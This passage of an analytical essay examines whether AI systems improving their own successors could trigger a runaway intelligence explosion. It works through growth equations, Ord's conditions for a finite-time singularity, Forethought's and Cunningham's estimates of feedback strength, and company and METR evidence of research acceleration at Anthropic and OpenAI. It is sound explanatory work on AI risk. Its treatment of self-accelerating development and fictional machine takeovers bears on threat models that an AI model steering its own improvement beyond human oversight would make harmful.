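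This objection casts doubt on the word "soon" in Chalmers's second and third premises, but doesn't affect his first. It also casts doubt on the link between designing AI and achieving things in the physical world. Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in years with hundreds of geniuses. But much of the project's effort went into enormous plants for producing uranium and plutonium, and a being that finished all the physics in a second would still have had to wait for them.

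In Luuk's simulations, intelligence helps an agent choose hypotheses but can't shorten the tests. Suppose a fraction r of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. An agent picks the best one with probability b and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of success in each test is b + (1 − b)r. If 1% of the hypotheses would lead to progress, an agent with b = 0.1 succeeds 10.9% of the time and one with b = 0.9 succeeds 90.1% of the time, about eight times as often. If half of them would, the cleverer agent succeeds less than twice as often as the other.

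In this model, an agent with b = 0.1 succeeds in one attempt in ten, so a perfect chooser, which succeeds every time, can be at most ten times as fast. But if ordinary researchers found the right idea only once in a million attempts, a perfect chooser could be up to a million times as fast. In the simulations, the cleverer agent's advantage on the digital task fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times when some steps required slow authorisation.

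Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people learn far less from their data than they could. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame. Perhaps it would, but it would also have thought of Newton's theory, and three frames could not show which was right. Astronomers needed precise observations of Mercury and of starlight bending around the Sun to tell them apart. Greater intelligence can help researchers choose better experiments and run fewer of them, but they would still have to make the necessary measurements.

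This problem affects AI research less than it affects medicine, because most AI experiments run on computers. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work. But training a large model can take months, and a cleverer designer does not make the same chips run faster. To shorten the generation time, the designer would have to find a quicker way to train the model, learn enough from smaller tests, or get more chips.

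## Under what conditions would AI improving AI run away?

The simplest answer comes from Bostrom, who models the rate of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. If an AI system does all the work of improving itself, a system twice as intelligent might put in twice the effort. On that assumption, if the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If the difficulty doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year. If improvement gets easier, the percentage growth rate itself rises and the system runs away.

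Say the system starts out growing at 100% a year. Once it is four times as intelligent, it still grows at 100% a year if the difficulty hasn't changed, at 25% if the difficulty has quadrupled, and at 400% if the difficulty has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

The ratio is hard to apply to real data because nobody can observe its two parts separately. If a laboratory's progress slows, its staff may be putting in less effort, or the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Economists who study research therefore replace the ratio with things they can count, such as researchers and computers.

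### When AI supplies the researchers

Several recent models of recursive self-improvement, Ord notes, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI software, it reads

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how quickly A improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. λ is at most 1, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. β is above zero and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, as in Thorstad's fishing pond.

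With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by 29%. The laboratory can offset this by hiring. If it doubles its research staff, efficiency can double 1.2 times before growth falls back to its old rate. The figure of 1.2 is λ/β, the *return to research*.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If H is the computing power that runs them, the amount of research labour is H × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this for L gives

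dA/dt = δ × H^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now supplies more researchers, who improve the software further. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so with the same chips it rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the return to research is above 1. This is the model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration. When it holds, the equation has the hyperbolic form, with λ − β as the earlier exponent e.

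The threshold is exact, but crossing it makes little difference at first. Suppose efficiency is doubling every three months when AI takes over the research. At a constant rate, a thousandfold improvement would take two and a half years. With a return of 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5), it takes 1.8 years, and the formula reaches infinity after 3.6 years. With a return of 0.8 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.75), the growth rate keeps falling, but the thousandfold improvement still arrives after 4.4 years, and people living through it would probably call that an explosion too.

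Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which the AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as roughly a lower limit, since AI systems could also spend some time making their successors cleverer.

### Forethought's estimates

Whether the return to research is above 1 is a question about data. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published the best-known estimates in 2025. Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI could run away through better software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden followed with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

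The best data came from image-recognition programs. Epoch AI, a group that collects statistics on AI, had estimated that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raised this figure because it leaves out the fact that better training methods also produce more capable models. They also lowered it because laboratories' computing power had been growing, so some of the progress credited to researchers came from extra chips. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

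They treated every part of that range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which puts the chance of a return above 1 at about 58%. After adding guesses about the initial speed-up and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling, they estimated a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

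These figures apply only once AI can replace human researchers completely. They also rest on much judgement, because the adjustments are about as large as the quantity they adjust. The data measure how well human researchers improved image recognition, but the forecast is about machines improving much more general systems. I think the figures show that the return is probably near 1, but nobody yet knows whether it is above or below.

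### Would experiments hold it up?

The main objection to the idea of a runaway is that AI systems doing research would need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. A million extra AI researchers might have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

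A standard formula from economics shows what is at stake:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, L is research labour as before, E is computing power for experiments, and ρ describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If L and E both start at 1 and E stays fixed while L grows without limit, research effort can never more than double when ρ is −1. The limit is about 5.7 times the starting level when ρ is −0.4, and 32 times when it is −0.2. When ρ is zero, there is no limit. A small difference in ρ therefore determines whether the bottleneck stops an explosion almost immediately or only after research has sped up many times over.

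In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied for Forethought that economists had estimated ρ from ordinary industries, where nobody has multiplied the workforce by a million while holding equipment fixed. A laboratory with abundant AI labour could also design its experiments more carefully, stop the unpromising ones early and run more of them at a small scale. And as software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them.

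That last point depends on how big the experiments have to be. If a laboratory only needs to reproduce last year's level of capability, doubling efficiency lets it run twice as many tests. If it has to test ideas at nearly the size of its largest model, and that model always uses all the computing power available, greater efficiency doesn't let it run any more tests.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. Labour seemed to replace it easily when they counted all experiments alike, but hardly at all when they assumed that experiments must keep pace with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

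There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that improved algorithms raised training efficiency by about 1.5 times a year in small models but 2.5 times a year in the largest ones. If better algorithms only help in ever larger training runs, progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they knew they would soon have more chips. Researchers with a fixed supply would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit small models.

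A proper test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both.

### How long each generation takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain in efficiency immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any research. The time one such cycle takes is the *generation time*.

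Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the one before. The table shows how many months it takes to reach a given capability on three schedules.

| Capability, compared with the start | Every generation takes 12 months | Generation n takes 12/n months | Each generation takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
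| About 1,000 | 120 | 35.1 | 23.98 |
| About 1 million | 240 | 43.2 | 23.99998 |

If each generation of AI takes 12 months to produce the next, capability grows exponentially. If the generation time instead halves each round (12 months, 6, 3 and so on), infinitely many generations fit into 24 months, and capability goes to infinity at the end of that period. The twentieth generation would take about a minute.

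On the middle schedule, the generations take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on. Their length approaches zero, but capability never reaches infinity because the total time has no limit. The second generation takes 6 months, the third and fourth together take 7, and the next four together take more than 6, as do the eight after that. Such groups continue without end, each adding at least 6 months. Growth is still faster than any exponential. Capability reaches about a thousand in month 35, a million in month 43 and a trillion in month 51, so it squares roughly every eight months.

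The second and third schedules are identical for the first 18 months, so an observer who had seen only those two generations could not tell whether a singularity was six months away or would never come.

### What Ord proved

Ord's August 2026 paper proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times must add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. Second, the gains in capability must add up to infinity, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

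If only finitely many generations of AI finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability, capability is finite on that date. It is also finite if infinitely many finish but their gains add up to a finite total. If infinitely many finish and their gains add up to an infinite total, capability passes every finite level before that date.

Greatly exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If each generation added just one point instead of doubling capability, capability would still reach infinity in month 24 on the halving schedule. On the 12-month schedule, it would stay finite at every date even if each generation squared the capability of the last.

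Ord shows that growth in the standard equation, where dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, can reach infinity at a finite date only if feedback is continuous. This corrects a common step in earlier models, which treated growing faster than an exponential as equivalent to reaching infinity at a finite date because the two coincide in that equation. For example, the hyperbola in the earlier table, dA/dt = 0.1 × A², starts at 1 and reaches infinity at year 10. If the gains feed back only once a year, the same rule gives 6.1 at year 10, about 16,000 at year 15 and 26 million at year 16, but never reaches infinity.

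In November 2025, Jafari and colleagues distinguished runaway growth, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, from very fast growth that stays finite. They also showed that if capability always grows at least as fast as a given hyperbolic law requires, it becomes infinite no later than that law predicts. A real system would have to sustain that growth until then, which it could not do if each generation of AI took some minimum time to produce.

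Ord thinks there almost certainly is such a minimum. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the instructions and tools around itself, but these leave the underlying model unchanged, so he expects the gains to run out early. Zhang and colleagues report that systems that criticise and revise their own answers currently tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse without outside feedback. Designing a better way to train a model, by contrast, takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

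With a minimum generation time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow quickly. Suppose each generation takes half as long as the last until the time reaches a minimum of one month. The first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes one month. If capability doubles with each generation, it reaches 16 times its starting level after 22.5 months and more than 65,000 times a year later. If every generation took 12 months, capability would be only 4 times its starting level by then.

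In a scenario Ord considers quite plausible, growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage, then speeds up as AI shortens the loop. It settles into a much faster exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and finally levels off. Ord also warns that even a fixed speed-up could be dangerous. If AI only made research ten times as fast, people would have a year to adjust to what would otherwise be a decade of progress.

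The theorem also affects what observers should measure. Because rising growth rates alone can't show that a singularity lies ahead, Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. The doubling time is a poor substitute, because it can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays fixed. In the yearly example above, capability doubles more than ten times between years 15 and 16, although the loop still takes a year.

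Even when a measure of AI ability does become infinite, the improvement behind it may be small. For example, if an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite, even if its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord warns that the same could happen with a widely used estimate of the length of tasks an AI system can complete, produced by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

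### A first attempt to measure the loop

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether existing AI systems already meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They describe a *core feedback loop* in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Here A is training efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability.

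In the simpler model, doubling the efficiency of AI automatically doubled the research workforce. That can't be assumed while people still do much of the work, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the links one by one. With the symbols used above, their condition is

(λ/β) × u × c > 1

The first term is the return to research. The second, u, is the fractional rise in research effort when AI capability rises by one point. The third, c, is the number of points capability rises when the natural logarithm of training efficiency rises by one. Capability here is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

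They set the return to research at 1, because training efficiency had been tripling each year while research staff and chips each roughly tripled. They estimated c at 6.5 from the scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power. The condition then becomes u > 1/6.5, so a laboratory would reach self-sustaining acceleration if each additional point on the index made its research more than about 15% more productive.

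They estimated the actual figure roughly. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start, and for the end they used a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. Quadrupling over 16 points means compound growth of about 9% per point, well below 15%.

Doubling training efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so the doubling raises effort by nearly half, but effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing. The product of the loop's three terms is about 0.56, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

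That result is less secure than the gap suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of progress in training efficiency, as high as tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it came from staff using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%, which is below either threshold.

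The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming steadily more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

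The loop could also cross the threshold and then weaken. Suppose training a model takes two jobs that cost $50 million each, and AI learns to do one of them for a hundredth of the cost. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further progress on the cheap job makes almost no difference. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt, while human researchers kept finding more.

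Money could strengthen the loop instead. More capable AI earns more, and its owners can spend that income on chips and data to produce still more capable AI. When the model includes these economic loops, they add to the core loop, so with a core loop of 0.56 they would need to supply another 0.44 to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues have too little data to estimate the strength of the economic loops, but expect them to work more slowly than the software loop.

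## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but these figures measure three different things: the share of the work AI does, how much it speeds up the research, and whether AI capabilities grow faster. A large share of the work may bring only a small speed-up. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI does all of it instantly, the project still takes 70% as long as before, so the work goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if research speeds up, capabilities may keep growing at the same rate if each improvement takes more work to find than the last.

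### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* The share was in the "low single-digits" before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming agent Claude Code. Both figures come from Anthropic itself.

Human review of all that code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule behind the calculation above.

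In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company defines "leads" as work at a level it labels AL4, in which people still supervise Claude. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders checked neither the definition nor the ratings. Anthropic's graph also shows that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

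OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based its claim on its own measurements. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, described by Fortune (2026) as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

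By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so agents put in about three-quarters of the total hours. But that count treats an hour an agent spends on a failed approach the same as a productive one, and a person can start several agents at once. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Both figures measure how much AI the staff used, not how much it achieved. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

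OpenAI also counted how often agents needed help. In tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful attempts involved at least one human intervention. An AI system classified the attempts, and it could score only tasks whose outcome was clear.

### How much faster the research goes

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, so asking researchers is an unreliable way to measure it. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results of a trial published in July 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower.

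The AI models in that trial are now long out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicates that newer models do speed programmers up, although METR's method for running such trials had become unreliable. The earlier trial still shows that people can feel faster while working more slowly.

This is a reason to discount the most dramatic figures from inside the companies. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount,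 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk.

Anthropic's public estimate was more restrained than its staff's. In August 2026 the company reported that AI had clearly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" on a sustained basis. A private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR read both versions and calculated from the private one that a leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the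 public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The numerical difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is trivial, but it mattered because readers could take "not yet" to mean that the company was well short of 2.

A July 2026 test shows where human researchers were still needed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work prepared for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

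Two cases are far too few to give a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the result fits OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning. It also contrasts with how well AI now reproduces finished research, where someone has already chosen a worthwhile question and answered it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

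Computing power also seems to limit the pace. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around experiments with its Astra model, and over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers soon made up for about 85% of the fall by doing more work on other models, which suggests that OpenAI had more experiments to run than its chips could handle. Its researchers were each running a record number of experiments that month, but the company points out that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so AI assistance cannot fully explain the record.

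### Time horizons

To find out whether capability itself is rising faster, we need a measure that works for both old and new systems. METR's *time horizon* is the best known. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, which the model may finish in minutes.

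According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

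METR originally estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected the recent horizons downwards by up to 20%, which is small compared with the growth.

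Since then, models have become too capable for the test to measure well. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. To estimate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If a model passes most of the longest tasks available, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts would change the estimate substantially. METR regards figures above 16 hours as unreliable. New tasks of that length are also slow to make, because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to time it.

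The horizons therefore show faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but they cannot show whether it sped up again in 2026.

### The index that kept to its line

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many tests, so it can keep rising after a model has mastered some of them. Epoch AI calculated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, almost twice as fast as before. A later calculation, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, a rise of about 16 points a year. The best score has therefore risen at a roughly steady rate for two years.

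A straight line on this index still means very rapid progress. As a rule of thumb, Epoch equates five points with a doubling of METR's time horizon. Fifteen points a year therefore means three doublings, so the tasks AI can handle become eight times as long each year. Capability would be growing exponentially by that measure, but the index doesn't show the doubling time getting shorter.

The change of pace in 2024 also came too early for AI research assistants to explain it, since Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025. Another explanation is reinforcement learning, a new kind of training in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that work. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power and can no longer expand so quickly.

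### METR looks inside Anthropic

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, studying the company's private records of test scores, computing power and staff numbers, and interviewing about fifteen people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

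METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

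One reason this chart bends while the public one stays straight is that METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Those models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Another reason is that the public trend follows the best model from any company, so one company can climb faster than the trend for a while by catching up with its rivals.

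The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

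METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, but that doesn't prove AI was, and METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low for the near future if AI takes over more of the research.

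Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

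The best evidence of acceleration comes from a group that saw far more than anyone else outside the company, and the public has to take much of it on trust. Still, it makes a real speed-up at Anthropic likely. Staff felt 12 times as productive, while the company was moving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that much of the gain in individual work doesn't carry over to finished models.

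### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI helps to improve AI. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argued that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies, and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

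Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's own records, in which its models completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes without human help. Naam estimated that the models reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and he saw little change by July. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 80% success on three-hour tasks. *AI 2027* had forecast 80% success on tasks of about 11 hours by July 2026, 44 times as long as Naam's estimate for real research. He concluded that benchmarks make AI look much closer to doing research by itself than it is.

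He admits that the comparison isn't like for like. Researchers give an agent awkward jobs in the middle of a project and leave much of the background unstated, whereas a benchmark task comes with clear instructions. The 15-minute figure is also better evidence about autonomy than about speed. If a researcher steps in three times, for ten minutes each time, while an agent does a six-hour task, the attempt fails Naam's test even though the researcher has spent only half an hour on six hours' work.

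His calculation rests on diminishing returns. Each gain in AI capability speeds up research less than the last, and each further improvement requires more computing power and money. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining when the loop's strength reaches 1. If, as he calculates, the loop has to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that threshold, its strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2.

What would a loop that weak do? Say human researchers make one unit of progress, and AI's contribution turns it into a further s units, where s is the strength of the loop. Those lead to s² more, and so on. The total is

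1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

as long as s is below 1. The table applies this to several estimates.

| Estimate | Loop strength | Pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, low end | 0.10 | 1.1 times |
| Naam, high end | 0.20 | 1.25 times |
| Implied by METR's central figures | 0.40 | 1.7 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| For comparison | 0.90 | 10 times |

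METR did not estimate the strength of the loop. The figure in the table assumes that the pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then have risen to only 1.2 times its old level, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace rose to between 1.3 and 3 times its old level, which is METR's wider range, and AI again caused 80% of the increase, the strength would be between about 0.18 and 0.53. The low end of that range is about the same as the high end of Naam's, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. All of these strengths are below 1. But the formula assumes that each improvement has already had its full effect, and if many effects are still to come, the loop is stronger than the speed-up so far implies.

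### The replies

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the later debate. Theo Jaffee, like Naam, pointed to AI's failure to fully automate even small research tasks. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by studying costs. They agreed that AI progress had accelerated, but found that each unit of progress had also become more expensive. Their economic model suggested that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

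METR's report challenges Naam most directly, because he had also argued that there was no sign yet of progress speeding up. That was a fair reading of the public data in September. Anthropic's internal data now suggest that progress is speeding up, though they cover only one company and one year. METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

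The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that AI research is much like mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. He argued that a computer can check the answers in both fields, so an AI system can practise thousands of times. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person, and it doesn't stop for nights or weekends. Patel therefore expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

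Patel is right that many AI experiments end in a number that a computer can check. But checking a proof is quick, whereas testing a new method on a very large model can take months of training, however fast the researcher works.

In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* examined the related idea that numbers could make up for what each AI system lacks. Naam argues that many agents working in parallel often solve a problem sooner, but add much less when the problem is too hard for any of them. In the experiments he collected, the gains from adding agents shrank quickly and sometimes seemed to stop. In the equation for research labour, that would mean a low λ, so doubling the number of AI researchers would bring much less than double the progress. He concedes that there are few such experiments, that most used far fewer agents than the millions people imagine,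 and that a better way of dividing up the work could change the result.

### The sign to look for

Neither a further rise in the share of code that Claude writes nor a higher figure in a staff poll would show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. As the table shows, the pace of progress could double even if the loop were too weak for that. If the loop's strength stayed at about 0.5, progress would level off at twice its old speed.

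AI would be driving its own acceleration if progress kept speeding up from one generation of models to the next while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. Companies are unlikely to hold both constant, but a company that records its staff, its computing power and the efficiency of its training methods can estimate how much of each gain these factors explain. METR's visit showed that Anthropic has much of this information. The clearest evidence would be two or three generations in a row in which the unexplained part grew faster each time, on tests that the company had not trained its models to pass.

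## Could robots be the trigger?

The feedback loop in AI research runs inside data centres and doesn't require robots. Films have taught people to expect robots anyway, because software is hard to show on screen. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, an essay from about 2014, criticises science fiction for being full of intelligent machines but hardly ever showing how they became intelligent. Skynet, the military computer system in *The Terminator*, just "got smart". In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American defence computer and a Soviet one start sharing information and merge into a single all-knowing mind within minutes. Both minds are software, and Skynet's metal soldiers only carry out its orders.

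A robot is a body with motors, sensors and a computer to control them. Good's argument depends on skill at designing AI, which doesn't require a body. An AI system that was good enough at AI research could start an intelligence explosion even if it couldn't pick up a cup. Skill at physical tasks alone, such as waiting tables, wouldn't be enough.

Capable robot bodies have also existed for a long time. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Neither led to runaway growth, because a person had to program every movement in advance or work the controls.

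The serious case for robots is that they could build more robots, along with the chips that AI runs on.

### Von Neumann's self-building machine

Von Neumann's idea of a critical level of complexity came from his work in the late 1940s on whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Living things reproduce, but a machine that did so would seem to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

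*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains John von Neumann's design for such a machine, which uses three units and a tape. A building unit reads the tape and builds whatever machine it describes. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes all three units, the result is a second machine with its own tape. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it. Biologists later found that living cells also use DNA in these two ways, reading it as instructions and copying it. Changes to the tape pass to later copies, so such machines could in principle evolve.

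Stanislaw Ulam suggested that von Neumann set the problem of self-replication on a grid of cells, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Von Neumann presented a design of this kind at Princeton in March 1953. The machine and its tape took up about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the time could handle, and nobody ran even a simplified version until the 1990s.

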